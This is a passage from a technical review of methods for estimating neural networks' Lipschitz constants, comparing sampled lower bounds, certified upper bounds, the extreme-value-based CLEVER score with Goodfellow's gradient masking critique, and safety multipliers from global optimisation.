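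Nazarov and colleagues' adaptive sampling, which concentrates on boxes where it has already found steep slopes, raised the ratio from 0.79 to 0.83 on that network and made no difference on the other trained ones. It took 45 seconds, compared with 12 for uniform sampling. LipMIP found the exact value in 6 seconds, so sampling may be unnecessary when a network is small enough for LipMIP.

Upper bounds on the same kinds of network are often further off than the samples, though not always. Jordan and Dimakis compared several methods for the ℓ∞ norm:

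| Method | Time on MNIST networks | Error, MNIST | Error, synthetic data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 sampled gradients | 0.3 s | −42% | −33% |
| LipMIP (exact) | 69 s | 0 | 0 |
| LipMIP's linear relaxation | 0.2 s | +39% | +362% |
| FastLip | 0.002 s | +63% | +388% |
| LipSDP | 21 s | +114% | +39% |
| Product of layer norms | under 0.001 s | +213% | +997% |

LipSDP gives the tightest upper bound on the synthetic networks but one of the loosest on MNIST, probably partly because of the choice of norm. LipSDP bounds the Lipschitz constant in the Euclidean norm, and Jordan and Dimakis converted that bound to the norm they used by multiplying it by √d, where d is the number of inputs. This factor is 28 for MNIST's 784 pixels but only 3.2 for the synthetic networks' ten inputs.

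Someone who has only the FastLip bound and the sampled maximum can't tell which is further from the exact value. On the synthetic networks, the sampled maximum is too low by a factor of 1.5 and the bound is too high by a factor of 4.9, so most of the gap between them comes from the bound. On the MNIST networks, the factors are 1.7 and 1.6, so the sampled maximum is slightly further off.

Comparing networks by their estimates is also risky. When Jordan and Dimakis widened a network's layers, the exact constant rose only slightly, while the absolute errors of the fast estimates kept growing. Someone relying on those estimates could easily have overestimated the effect of width.

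### Networks built to have a known constant

Another way to check an estimate is to build a network whose constant is easy to work out. One example is a network that sums max(0, xᵢ) over 784 input coordinates, with a cube centred on the origin as the neighbourhood. Each entry of the gradient is 1 if its coordinate is positive and 0 otherwise. Under the ℓ∞ norm, the slope at a point is therefore the number of positive coordinates, and the constant is 784, reached where all of them are positive.

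A random point has about 392 positive coordinates, with a standard deviation of 14. The steepest of 1,000 random points typically has a slope of about 437, or 56% of the constant. Nazarov and colleagues mention a 2024 paper whose baseline sampled 500,000 uniformly random points. On this network, that many points would typically reach 458, or 58%. Using 500 times as many samples adds less than three percentage points because the chance that a random point has all its coordinates positive is 1 in 10<sup>236</sup>. Two upper bounds, FastLip and the product of the layers' ℓ∞ norms, both equal the constant, 784, exactly.

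For a second network, sampling gives the correct constant but the upper bounds are far too large. Two ReLUs can compute max(0, x) − max(0, −x), which equals x. A stack of 133 such blocks still returns its input unchanged, so its Lipschitz constant is 1, and any gradient sampled away from the kink at zero is exactly 1. But the product of the layers' operator norms is 2 for each block, because it allows both units to be on at the same time. For the whole stack, the product is 2<sup>133</sup>, or about 10<sup>40</sup>. FastLip makes the same error on a ball around zero, and so does LipSDP.

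We therefore cannot tell from a gap of 40 orders of magnitude between the upper bound and the sampled estimate whether the estimate is accurate. The estimate could be exactly right, or the function could have a spike with slope 10<sup>40</sup> so narrow that it affects none of the samples, in which case the upper bound would be roughly right.

### Larger image classifiers

Gaps of this size occur in real networks. In *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, Khromov and Singh (2023) studied ResNet50, an image classifier with about 25 million weights, trained on the ImageNet photo collection. Their lower bound is the largest Jacobian norm over 200,000 training images, and their upper bound is the product of the layers' norms. The upper bound was around 10<sup>27</sup> before training, and by the end of training the bounds differed by about 40 orders of magnitude.

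The two bounds also follow different trends. According to the curves that Khromov and Singh fitted, the upper bound rose about twentyfold between epochs 60 and 90 of training, while the lower bound rose by about 22%. They conclude that the upper bound gives little information about the network and that the lower bound is close to what they call the effective Lipschitz constant, the steepest slope on and around the data distribution. That slope is easier to estimate than the steepest slope anywhere in a ball.

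Their clearest evidence is a toy classifier with two inputs and 45 training points. The largest Jacobian norm at the training points was 135.8, within 6% of the maximum of 144.2 on a grid of a million points covering the input square. The upper bound on the Lipschitz constant was 389.1. The steepest slopes lay near the boundaries between classes, as did the training points. A grid can cover a two-dimensional input space, but the same check is impossible with 150,528 pixel values.

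For larger networks, Khromov and Singh looked for steeper points near the data. For a network with 40 inputs and 4,000 training examples, they measured slopes at the test examples and a million mixtures of two examples, as well as at the training examples. The largest slope over this enlarged set stayed much closer to the lower bound than to the upper one. For ResNet18, a smaller relative of ResNet50, they averaged all pairs of the 1,000 images with the steepest slopes, which shifted the distribution of slopes upwards by less than a factor of two.

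They point out that this shift is tiny compared with the distance to the upper bound, but almost any lower bound would look accurate next to an upper bound 10<sup>40</sup> times as large. A factor of two matters a great deal for a safe radius. Testing mixtures of images also covers only a small part of the input space, because each mixture lies on a line between two photographs.

The lower bound also keeps rising with more images. For ResNet18, Khromov and Singh computed the Jacobian norm on all of ImageNet's about 1.2 million training images, then took the maximum over random subsets.

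| Images in the subset | Average maximum | Below the full set's maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 220.5 | 21% |
| 100,000 | 235.0 | 16% |
| 200,000 | 249.3 | 11% |
| 400,000 | 262.2 | 6% |

Each doubling of the subset size adds 13 or 14 to the maximum. The values in the last column would shrink towards zero for any network, because a larger subset is more likely to contain the steepest image in the collection, so their decline is not evidence that the estimate is converging. Nothing in these figures indicates that the maximum would stop rising with more images. The maximum also varies widely between subsets of the same size, with a standard deviation of about 24 for 50,000 images.

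### Whether adversarial inputs are a strong test

Khromov and Singh also tried adversarial inputs on six convolutional networks of different widths, trained on the small photographs of the CIFAR-10 dataset. They altered each training image with 1,000 steps of projected gradient descent, an attack that repeatedly changes the image to increase the classification loss while staying within a Euclidean distance of 0.5 of the original. Then they computed the largest Jacobian norm over the altered images.

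| Network width | Largest slope, original images | Largest slope, attacked images | Change | Largest secant slope from original to attacked image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 148.3 | 139.5 | −5.9% | 118.2 |
| 7 | 633.7 | 658.0 | +3.8% | 507.0 |
| 10 | 756.4 | 739.0 | −2.3% | 601.2 |
| 20 | 172.2 | 173.1 | +0.5% | 140.5 |
| 30 | 123.6 | 129.1 | +4.5% | 102.7 |
| 40 | 106.4 | 102.1 | −4.0% | 86.8 |

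The attack raised the lower bound in three networks, by at most 4.5%, and lowered it in the other three. This is roughly what one would expect if the original lower bound were already close to the steepest slope within reach.

But one would also expect this result from an attack that maximises the loss rather than the slope, because the loss can keep rising after the slope has started to fall. In the two-input example, the slope was highest near the boundary between classes. An attack that keeps increasing the loss pushes an image across such a boundary into the wrong class, where the function may be flatter. In half the networks, the attack finished with a slope below its starting value, which could not have happened in a search that climbed the slope and kept its best point.

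The results don't contradict the claim that the lower bound is close, but they hardly test it. A better test would be to search directly for the largest slope, starting with networks small enough for LipMIP to compute the exact constant. If the search regularly reached that constant, its failure to find steeper points in a larger network would be stronger evidence that the lower bound is close.

Finite differences do better in the last column of the table, where the secant slopes along the attack directions are about 80% of the largest Jacobian norm on the original images. For a network with ten outputs and the 3,072 input dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image, the slope in a random direction is typically at most 6% of the steepest slope at the same point. An attack therefore gives far better probe directions than random sampling, even if it is poor at finding points where the network is steeper.

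### What random networks predict

When a sampled estimate and a certified bound are far apart, probability theory can sometimes help to decide which one is inaccurate. Suppose a network has d inputs and one hidden layer of m ReLUs, with independent standard normal weights in the first layer and independent normal output weights with variance 1/m. At any given input, about half of the ReLUs are active, and the gradient's length is close to √(d/2).

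The steepest slope anywhere is the largest gradient over all the on/off patterns that occur. Each pattern corresponds to a region cut out by m hyperplanes through the origin, and the number of regions is at most

$$N = 2\sum_{k=0}^{d-1}\binom{m-1}{k}.$$

For a single pattern, the probability that the gradient's length exceeds its average by more than t‖W₁‖/√m is at most exp(−t²/2), where ‖W₁‖ is the first layer's operator norm. Summing this probability over all N patterns shows that a t slightly larger than √(2 ln N) is enough to cover every pattern at once with high probability.

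With d = 100 and m = 10,000, ln N is about 553 and t is about 33. The operator norm divided by √m is about 1.1, and the average length for any pattern is at most about 10. The constant is therefore at most about 48, with roughly 98% probability. The slope at a typical point is about 7, so a single gradient sampled there underestimates the constant by at most a factor of about seven, even though the number of patterns has 241 digits. The product of the layers' norms gives a looser upper bound of about 110.

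In measurements on small random networks, sampling does reasonably well. Jordan and Dimakis's estimate from 1,000 samples fell 30% short of the exact value on networks with two hidden layers of 16 units. In Nazarov and colleagues' test on untrained networks, the maximum over 50,000 samples tracked LipMIP's exact values for as many layers as LipMIP could handle, while LipSDP's upper bound was much too high.

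The theory also explains why products of norms grow so quickly with depth. The usual starting weights for a ReLU layer with m inputs have variance 2/m, which keeps the slope at a typical point about the same from layer to layer. But the operator norm of a large square layer with these weights is about 2.8, so after 50 layers the product is around 10<sup>22</sup> while the typical slope has barely changed. ResNet50 has other components, such as shortcuts between layers, so this product isn't directly comparable with ResNet50's upper bound of 10<sup>27</sup> before training. But the calculation suggests that most of the gap before training comes from the upper bound being too high.

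The counting argument doesn't carry over directly to deep networks, because the patterns in later layers depend on the same random weights as the slopes. It also stops applying once training begins, because the weights are no longer independent. Training changes the slopes a lot, and in Khromov and Singh's network with 40 inputs and 256 hidden units, the lower bound grew by a factor of 63.

### Transformers and changes to the weights

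For transformers, there is no useful upper bound to compare sampled estimates with, because standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant over all inputs. Khromov and Singh therefore gave only a lower bound for a 12-layer vision transformer, which they measured on 50,000 ImageNet images. For ResNet18, the maximum over a sample of that size was 21% below the maximum over the full training set, so the transformer's figure may also be below its maximum over all of ImageNet.

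Limiting the size of the inputs makes the constant finite but doesn't make the bounds useful. For example, Castin and colleagues' bound for one attention layer is about 2,700 if we assume, for illustration, 100 tokens with vectors of length √768, a score matrix with norm 0.1 and a value matrix with norm 1. Multiplying this bound across 12 layers gives about 10<sup>41</sup>, before counting the feed-forward and normalisation layers.

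Xu and Sivaranjani's newer method covers feedforward networks, and Nazarov and colleagues wrote in September 2025 that their new method was still far from the scale of foundation models. Neither paper provides an exact constant for a language model that could be used to check a sampled estimate.

All the comparisons above concern changes to inputs. LipMIP's encoding requires fixed weights, because the product of a weight and a unit's output is not linear if both can vary. If only one layer's weights change and the input is fixed, the values entering that layer are fixed too, so the output is again a ReLU network's function of the quantities that vary. For a very small network, one could then compute the exact constant for that layer's weights and compare it with estimates from random weight perturbations. But fine-tuning usually changes many layers at once, and their effects multiply.

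## Extrapolating the maximum with extreme value theory

The largest sampled slope can't exceed the true constant, but the spread of the other large slopes gives some idea of how much higher the maximum might be. Wood and Zhang (1996), in *Estimation of the Lipschitz constant of a function*, used this idea to estimate the constant for optimisation algorithms that need one. They take the largest slope from each of many samples, fit a reverse Weibull distribution to these maxima, and use the distribution's upper endpoint as the estimate. This estimate can exceed every observed slope, but it can also exceed the true constant, so unlike the largest sampled slope, it isn't a lower bound.

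### Where the reverse Weibull distribution comes from

Let Y be the slope at a random sample and L the largest possible slope. Suppose that the chance of sampling a slope within z of L falls like a power of z:

$$P(Y > L - z) \approx K z^{c}.$$

Then n independent samples all stay below L − z with probability

$$(1 - Kz^{c})^{n} \approx \exp(-nKz^{c}).$$

This is a reverse Weibull distribution with endpoint L and shape c. Its scale shrinks as n grows. Fitting the distribution to many maxima gives estimates of the endpoint, shape and scale together.

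The typical gap between the largest of n slopes and L is proportional to n<sup>−1/c</sup>. For f(a, b) = 3a + 2b² on the unit disc, c is 1.5, so taking eight times as many points cuts the gap to a quarter. If the function has d inputs but depends only on a and b, c is (d + 1)/2. Halving the gap then takes 45 times as many points with ten inputs, and 10<sup>118</sup> times as many with 784.

A bounded slope does not guarantee a reverse Weibull limit. *Asymptotically Optimal Learning for Parametric Prophet Inequalities* (2026) states the exact condition, which concerns the level that one sample in t exceeds on average. The gap between this level and the endpoint L must shrink like a power of t, apart from factors that vary more slowly than any power. If the chance of a slope within z of L is e<sup>−1/z</sup>, the gap is 1/ln t, which shrinks too slowly. The maxima then approach a Gumbel distribution,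 which has no upper endpoint, even though no slope exceeds L.

The samples also cannot establish the shape of the tail beyond their maximum, so extrapolating past it requires an assumption about the tail. *Extreme Binary Classification* (2026), which concerns classifiers that must almost never miss a positive case, makes the same point about thresholds.

### How CLEVER works

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) adapted the idea to image classifiers in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. Their method, CLEVER, samples gradient norms instead of slopes between pairs of points, which removes step and direction error. It estimates how far an image can move before the classifier could assign it a particular wrong class.

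1. Subtract the wrong class's score from the predicted class's score. The difference g is positive at the image, and the label can change to the wrong class only once g reaches zero.
2. Draw 1,024 uniformly random points in a ball of radius R around the image. Compute the gradient of g at each point by backpropagation, and keep the largest dual norm.
3. Repeat this for 500 batches, which gives 500 maxima.
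4. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to the maxima by maximum likelihood, meaning that the fit picks the endpoint, scale and shape that make the observed maxima most probable.
5. Divide g at the image by the fitted endpoint. The result, capped at R, is the CLEVER score.
6. To cover every wrong class, repeat the procedure for each one and keep the smallest score.

The score is the safe radius formula with the fitted endpoint in place of the true Lipschitz constant. Computing it with these settings requires 512,000 gradients per image and wrong class. On one graphics card of the time, this took about 24 minutes for MobileNet, a small image classifier, and 74 minutes for the larger Inception-v3. Weng and colleagues found that 50 or 100 batches usually gave nearly the same score.

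They tested 11 networks with R = 5: four trained on MNIST digits, four on CIFAR-10 and three on ImageNet. They checked the fits with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the observed distribution and the fitted one. Depending on the network, norm and target class, between 93.3% and 100% of the fits passed at the 5% significance level.

That pass rate is weaker evidence of a good fit than it seems, because the test compares the maxima with a curve fitted to those same maxima, which makes it too lenient. A correctly calibrated test at this level rejects 5% of perfect fits, but many of these groups had no rejections at all.

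### Agreement with attacks

Weng and colleagues compared the scores with the sizes of successful adversarial perturbations. A valid safe radius can't exceed the distance to any input that fools the network. The table shows averages in the Euclidean norm for some of the networks. The attack is Carlini and Wagner's, which searches for the smallest successful perturbation. The last column uses Wood and Zhang's pairwise slopes instead of gradient norms.

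| Network | Target class | Attack distance | CLEVER score | Score from pairwise slopes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, seven-layer | least likely | 2.377 | 1.257 | 9.947 |
| MNIST, seven-layer with bounded ReLUs | least likely | 2.349 | 3.312 | 52.058 |
| MNIST, one hidden layer | runner-up | 1.128 | 1.383 | 7.853 |
| CIFAR-10, seven-layer | least likely | 0.836 | 0.156 | 2.630 |
| CIFAR-10, one hidden layer | runner-up | 0.262 | 0.599 | 4.949 |
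| ResNet-50 | least likely | 0.767 | 0.357 | – |
| Inception-v3 | least likely | 0.628 | 0.524 | – |

In three of these rows, the average CLEVER score is larger than the average attack distance, so the fitted endpoint must have been below the true constant for at least some images. For Inception-v3, the average score is no larger than the average attack distance, but the score exceeded the attack distance for 25% of the images. For MobileNet and ResNet-50, this happened for at most 4% of the images.

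A good fit to the maxima can still give the wrong endpoint, as the two networks with one hidden layer show most clearly. All of their fits passed the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, but on CIFAR-10 with the runner-up class as the target, the average score was more than twice the average attack distance.

A score below the attack distance may still be too high, because a better attack might succeed at a distance below the score. Weng and colleagues also present the scores as a way to compare networks, but the scores didn't always change in the same direction as the attack distances. In the Euclidean norm, defensive distillation, which retrains a network on the original network's output probabilities, raised both the average scores and the average Carlini–Wagner distances on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Bounded ReLUs lowered both on CIFAR-10, but on MNIST they raised the scores while the attack distances fell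 slightly.

Pairwise slopes did much worse than gradient norms. On the seven-layer networks in the first and fourth rows, they gave scores 8 and 17 times as large as CLEVER's. Direction error probably explains most of this. Among 512,000 random directions, the steepest slope is typically about 1/6 of the gradient norm with MNIST's 784 inputs, and about 1/11 with CIFAR-10's 3,072. Fitting a distribution to the maxima doesn't correct for directions far from all the sampled ones.

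### Extrapolation in many dimensions

The distance from typical batch maxima to the endpoint is roughly c times their spread. If c is large, a fit must extrapolate a long way, and a small change in the shape of the curve moves the estimated endpoint a lot.

*SCORE* (Zanotta, Stinis and Drgoňa, 2026) derives c for a quantity with a single smooth peak. Near a quadratic peak, the points whose values lie within z of the maximum fill a region whose width is proportional to √z. With d variables, its volume is proportional to z<sup>d/2</sup>, so c is d/2. For 500 variables, c is 250.

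Statisticians usually estimate ξ = −1/c, which is −0.004 here. With 500 batch maxima, the standard error of ξ is about 0.03, several times the magnitude of ξ itself, so the fit can't distinguish an endpoint 250 spreads above the maxima from one 30 spreads above, or from no endpoint at all. Reducing the standard error to half the magnitude of ξ would take about 120,000 maxima.

For the sum of 784 ReLUs, extrapolation closes only about a tenth of the gap between the largest sampled slope and the true Lipschitz constant. The ℓ∞ constant on a cube around the origin is 784, while the largest of all 512,000 sampled slopes is typically 458. The maxima of CLEVER-sized batches are around 437, and a reverse Weibull distribution with an endpoint of about 490 fits them closely. Making the weights slightly unequal avoids ties between slopes and hardly changes these numbers.

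ReLU networks also violate the theory's assumptions in a more basic way. In an appendix, Weng and colleagues show that the gradient norm of a network with one hidden layer of ReLUs takes only finitely many values, one for each linear piece. The steepest piece in the ball has positive volume, so once batches are large enough, nearly every batch maximum equals the local Lipschitz constant and there is no reverse Weibull limit. At practical batch sizes, a network with very many pieces can still produce maxima whose distribution looks smooth. The fitted shape then describes how slopes vary among the pieces that the samples reached.

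### Goodfellow's objection

In *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, Goodfellow (2018) objected that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound." Gradient masking is anything that makes a network's gradients useless for finding adversarial inputs without removing those inputs.

His construction puts a rounding step in front of an ordinary, vulnerable network:

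$$h(x) = \frac{\lceil 255x\rceil}{255}.$$

This rounds each pixel up to a multiple of 1/255. Images usually have about 256 brightness levels, so the network works much as before. But h is flat except at its jumps, so every sampled gradient is zero, as if the network were constant, and CLEVER returns its highest possible score, R. Adversarial inputs still exist at nearly the same distances. For the seven-layer MNIST network, attacks aimed at any wrong class succeeded at an average distance of 1.5, so a score of 5 would be more than three times too large.

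CLEVER assumes the function is Lipschitz, which a staircase is not, so Goodfellow replaced each jump with a steep ramp that takes up a fraction δ of the step. Shrinking δ makes the ramps steeper, which increases the true constant, and narrower, so samples are less likely to land on them.

With many pixels, the ramps have to be extremely narrow for sampling to miss them. CLEVER's 512,000 samples of a 784-pixel image contain about 400 million pixel values, and one value on a ramp is enough to make the gradient non-zero. At δ = 10<sup>−10</sup>, there is a 96% chance that no value lands on a ramp. At δ = 1/5, the width in Goodfellow's illustration, about a fifth of the pixels in each sample would be on ramps. The gradient norm would then typically be about twice its value without the rounding, and the score would fall. His argument only requires that some sufficiently small δ works, such as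 10<sup>−10</sup>.

Masking can also arise by accident. A sigmoid unit, which maps its input to a value between 0 and 1, can saturate so far that the computer rounds its gradient to zero. Goodfellow's main practical complaint was that CLEVER gives no warning when this happens, so a user can't tell whether a high score comes from a robust network or a masked one.

### How far the reply answers him

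In *On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018), Weng, Zhang and colleagues replied that CLEVER is a tool for people who know how their network processes its input. Such a user can keep the rounding step in the forward pass but treat it as the identity function in the backward pass. The gradient is then that of the network after the rounding step, evaluated at the rounded image. They also pointed out that CLEVER uses the scores before the final softmax, so saturation in the softmax does not affect it.

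They tested these substitute gradients on DenseNet-121, an ImageNet classifier, with 100 images and two input transformations that hide gradients. Neither transformation made the network look more robust. For random target classes, the average score was 0.356 without a transformation, 0.262 after reducing each colour channel to three bits, and 0.278 after JPEG compression. The average attack distance was 0.528.

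This answers the staircase objection if the user knows about the staircase, but it doesn't solve silent failure. Backpropagation works normally on the ramp version and correctly returns zero at almost every point, so the user has no sign that another gradient is needed. Weng and colleagues report no test of that version. The substitute gradients also describe a different function from the one in use. The staircase network has no finite Lipschitz constant, so the safe-radius theorem doesn't apply to it, whatever its score. Weng and colleagues' claim that the technique lets them "safely" eliminate Goodfellow's concerns is too strong.

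The same paper introduces a second-order score for networks with smooth activations. It combines the exact gradient at the image with an estimate of the largest curvature in the ball. If g is the margin, b the gradient norm at the image and a the largest curvature, the safe radius is

$$\frac{-b+\sqrt{b^2+2ag}}{a}.$$

For f(a, b) = 3a + 2b² with a margin of 2.5, a gradient norm of 3 and a curvature of at most 4, the formula gives a radius of 0.596. The true Lipschitz constant gives 0.5, so a valid curvature bound makes the radius less conservative.

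CLEVER, however, estimates the curvature by sampling it and fitting another reverse Weibull distribution, so it can miss a region of high curvature just as it can miss a steep one. On a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network with the least likely class as the target, the original method's scores averaged 0.057 and the second-order method's averaged 0.051, compared with an attack distance of 0.310. Individual scores differed more than the averages. The second-order score was larger for 46% of the images, by an average of 44%, and the original score was larger for the rest, by an average of 47%.

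### A confidence limit on the endpoint

If the fitted endpoint is uncertain, one can use the upper end of its confidence interval instead. *Planning with Learned Dynamics* (Knuth, Chou and colleagues, 2020) does this for robots whose motion planner relies on a neural network's predictions. The paper bounds the prediction error at a new point by the error at a nearby training point plus a Lipschitz constant times the distance between the points. An underestimated constant would make the planner rely on the network too far from its training data.

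They fit a reverse Weibull distribution to maxima of pairwise slopes, check it with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, and add an allowance to the endpoint:

$$\hat L = \hat\gamma + \Phi^{-1}(\rho)\,s.$$

Here γ̂ is the fitted endpoint, s is its standard error, and Φ⁻¹ converts the desired confidence ρ into a number of standard errors. With ρ = 0.975, the allowance is 1.96 standard errors. The method needs three such constants, so the overall confidence is 0.975³, or about 93%. The results for the constant of the prediction error were:

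| System | States and controls | Samples | Fitted endpoint | Allowance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-dimensional toy system | 4 | 1,000 | 0.117 | 0.0007 |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 1,000,000 | 0.205 | 0.011 |
| Robot arm, no obstacles | 14 | 275 | 0.087 | 0.001 |
| Robot arm, obstacles | 14 | 1,696 | 0.156 | 0.010 |

Knuth and colleagues state that the confidence level holds only if the samples are independent and the maxima follow a reverse Weibull distribution, and only in the limit of infinitely many slopes per batch. The formula also assumes that errors in the fitted endpoint are normally distributed. According to standard likelihood theory, this requires a shape parameter c above 2, which the disc example, with c = 1.5, does not satisfy.

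In the third row, 275 samples yield at most 137 separate pairs, which must be divided into batches. This is very few for a 14-dimensional space, yet the allowance is only about 1% of the endpoint. The standard error measures how much the endpoint would vary if the fit were repeated with new batches of the same size, not how much steeper the function gets in regions the batches are unlikely to reach. For the sum of 784 ReLUs, the standard error would be roughly 20, so the upper limit would be around 530, while the true constant is 784.

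In simulation, the quadrotor executed 500 plans and the arm executed 20, all without collisions. The arm's largest tracking error was 0.107, within the predicted bound of 0.111. These runs support the bound along the planned paths, but they don't test the constant over the whole region where it is supposed to hold.

### A steep region that contributes no sample

Suppose a network is unusually steep inside a smaller ball with half the radius of the neighbourhood. With ten input dimensions, a random point lands there once in 1,024 draws on average, so about 63% of CLEVER's batches contain such a point and the region can influence the fit. With 20 dimensions, the chance that any of the 512,000 samples lands there is only 39%. With 30, it is 0.05%.

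If no sample lands in the steep region, the batch maxima, the test result, the fitted endpoint and its confidence interval are the same as they would be without it, however steep it is. This is the same problem as a spike between the samples, and a good fit can't rule it out. Extreme value theory is still correct in the limit, because large enough batches would include the region, but the batch size needed doubles with every extra input to the network.

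When only one or two samples land in such a region, a few maxima can be far above the rest and distort the fit. Whatever the cause, fitted endpoints are sometimes much too high. *A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks* (2022) compared CLEVER with a validated method, whose bounds are proved. CLEVER's estimates were on average only about 1% lower. But at one point in the training of a network with 3,000 neurons, CLEVER gave an estimate of about 127, compared with less than 4 at all other points. The validated method showed that the 127 was wrong. With CLEVER alone, it would have been impossible to tell whether the network had briefly become steep or the fit had failed.

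### Use since 2018

CLEVER soon became easy to run through the software library documented in *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), which describes the method as relying on an estimate. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), citing Goodfellow, says the method has a soundness problem, meaning that its claimed bound can be false.

Recent papers still cite CLEVER, though not always with that caveat. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, the 2026 review, presents it as a way to estimate local constants. *Lipschitz-aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness* (2025) mentions it among works that seek tighter upper bounds, although a fitted endpoint is not an upper bound. *Accuracy estimation of neural networks by extreme value theory* (2025) applies similar statistics to a network's largest errors instead of its slopes.

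Wood and Zhang's original procedure is also still recommended. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) proposes a way for a system to explore without entering unsafe states. The method requires a Lipschitz constant, which the paper suggests estimating from recorded data by fitting a reverse Weibull distribution to the largest slopes. If the recorded data contain no pairs from a steep region, the maxima will not include any slopes from that region.

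In a recent application to control theory, Zanotta and colleagues try to show that a system returns to rest from every starting state in a region. This requires an energy-like quantity to decrease everywhere in the region, so they estimate the maximum of its rate of change and check that it is negative. They search for high values with noisy gradient ascent from many starting points, which finds them more easily than uniform sampling does. They then fit an extreme value distribution to the batch maxima, repeat the fit on resampled data, and take a high percentile of the fitted endpoints as an upper confidence limit. They applied this method to a system with 500 variables at a nominal confidence of 99.99%.

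The guarantee assumes that the noisy searches have run long enough to represent the whole region. A finite run can't establish this in general, and they say that passing a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test doesn't prove it, so they call the result a conditional statistical certificate. Their theory also excludes plateaus at the maximum, so it would not cover the slope of a ReLU network, which is constant on each linear piece.

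## How safety multipliers are chosen

Multiplying the largest observed slope by a fixed number above one is much simpler than fitting a distribution to the slopes. The practice comes from global optimisation, the search for the lowest value of a function that may have many local minima. The field has a convergence theorem for such multipliers, but it doesn't give a specific value to use.

### Strongin's reliability parameter

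The multiplier was first used in optimisation to fix a method by S. A. Piyavskii, which finds the minimum of a function on an interval if the function's Lipschitz constant L is known. The function can't fall faster than L, so its values at two points limit how low it can go between them.

1. Evaluate the function at both ends of the interval.
2. Between each pair of neighbouring trial points, draw a line of slope L downwards from each point. The height at which the lines meet is the lowest value the function could take there.
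3. Evaluate the function next at the lowest of these meeting points.
4. Stop when the interval chosen for the next trial is short enough.

L is rarely known in practice. A family of methods going back to R. G. Strongin's work in the 1970s replaces it with an estimate that the search updates as it goes. Lera and Sergeyev (2013), in *Acceleration of univariate global optimization algorithms working with Lipschitz functions*, write the estimate as

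$$\hat L = \mu\,\max(\xi, H),$$

where H is the largest slope between neighbouring trial points and ξ is a tiny positive number that keeps the estimate above zero. The multiplier μ, which they call the reliability parameter, must be greater than one.

Their theorem guarantees that the search converges to the global minimum if, from some iteration onwards, the estimate is at least the local Lipschitz constant of the interval that contains the minimum. They also prove that, for every function with a finite L, this condition holds when the multiplier μ is above some threshold μ*. The estimate is never below μξ, so a multiplier of L/ξ is always large enough. With their ξ of 10⁻⁸ and an L of 1, that multiplier would be 100 million. Smaller multipliers usually work, but how small depends on the function.

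Sergeyev and Kvasov (2015), in *A deterministic global optimization using smooth diagonal auxiliary functions*, prove a similar result for functions of several variables, using a multiplier on the Lipschitz constant of the gradient. They note that a larger multiplier makes the search more reliable, while a smaller one makes it faster but more likely to converge to the wrong point. *Index Information Algorithm with Local Tuning for Solving Multidimensional Global Optimization Problems* (2011) also guarantees convergence only for multipliers above an unknown threshold.

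Lera and Sergeyev chose the multiplier by starting at 1.1 and increasing it in steps of 0.1 until the search found the global minimum of every function in a test series. On 20 standard functions, 1.1 was enough for the methods that estimate L, and Lera and Sergeyev used 1.2 for those that estimate the derivative's Lipschitz constant. With 1.1 and the looser of two accuracy settings, the basic method averaged 242 evaluations, compared with 315 for Piyavskii's method with the exact L. The estimate was probably often below L, which speeds up the search.

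In optimisation, an underestimate away from the minimum does no harm, because the theorem only requires a high enough estimate around the minimum. But a safe radius requires an upper bound over the whole neighbourhood, so a multiplier that works well in optimisation may be too small for safety.

### The warning of Hansen, Jaumard and Lu

Hansen, Jaumard and Lu (1992), in *On using estimates of Lipschitz constants in global optimization*, constructed a class of one-variable functions for which a search that uses an estimated Lipschitz constant misses the global minimum "even if the multiple is arbitrarily large".

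An example shows how a search can go wrong. Let f(x) = x on the interval from 0 to 1, except for a narrow V-shaped dip between 0.69 and 0.71 that reaches −1 at 0.7. The true constant is 171, the slope on the right side of the dip. With μ = 2, the search evaluates f at 0, 1, 0.25, 0.0625 and 0.4375. All later trials are below 0.25 and close in on the false minimum at 0. Every observed slope is 1, so the estimate stays at 2.

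A larger multiplier makes the search place more trials near 0.7 before it settles at 0, but gaps remain there, and a narrower dip can fit into one of them, so no multiplier is large enough for all functions of this kind. For the dip above, μ = 171 would be enough, because some pair of neighbouring trials always has a slope of at least 1. This agrees with the convergence theorem, but knowing that 171 is enough requires already knowing the constant.

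The warning applies to one variable, where a hundred trials can cover an interval fairly densely. Sampling a neighbourhood with thousands of dimensions leaves much larger gaps.

### Replacing the fixed multiplier

*Global optimization of Lipschitz functions* (2017) rounds the largest observed slope up to the next value on a fixed grid. If the grid consists of powers of two, a slope of 5 becomes 8. As long as the true constant is at most 8, the estimate is high enough once any observed slope exceeds 4. The paper proves that uniform random sampling gives a high enough estimate after finitely many evaluations, but in high dimensions the number of evaluations needed can be impractically large.

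In data-driven control, engineers design a controller from recorded data without a full model of the system. Chakrabarty and colleagues reject Strongin's overestimates for this purpose as "provably unreliable". Instead, they fit a smooth density to the observed slopes and use the largest slope at which the density is at least a small threshold β. Smoothing spreads each slope over a range, so this estimate usually lies somewhat above the largest observed slope. Lowering β raises the estimate further, much like increasing a multiplier.

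The tests of the method used five functions of one variable, including one designed to defeat Strongin's estimate. With 100 or 500 data points and β of 0.01 or 0.0001, every run overestimated the constant, and the average estimates were 0.5% to 15% too high. These results are good, but functions of one variable have no direction error, and 100 points leave little location error. The smoothing extends the estimate by an amount that depends on the spread of the observed slopes, so it can't account for a steep region that contains no data points.

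They also prove that any controller design conditions that hold with an overestimate of the constant also hold with the true constant. There is no such guarantee with an underestimate.

### Raising the constant after a violation

Uchida, Hamano and colleagues (2024), in *CMA-ES for Safe Optimization*, adjust the multiplier during use. Their method, safe CMA-ES, searches for a system's best settings while trying to avoid settings that violate a safety limit. It draws a batch of candidates from a normal distribution, moves any candidate outside the estimated safe region into it, evaluates the batch and updates the distribution. The estimated safe region is a union of balls around known safe settings. Each ball's radius is the margin divided by an estimated Lipschitz constant.

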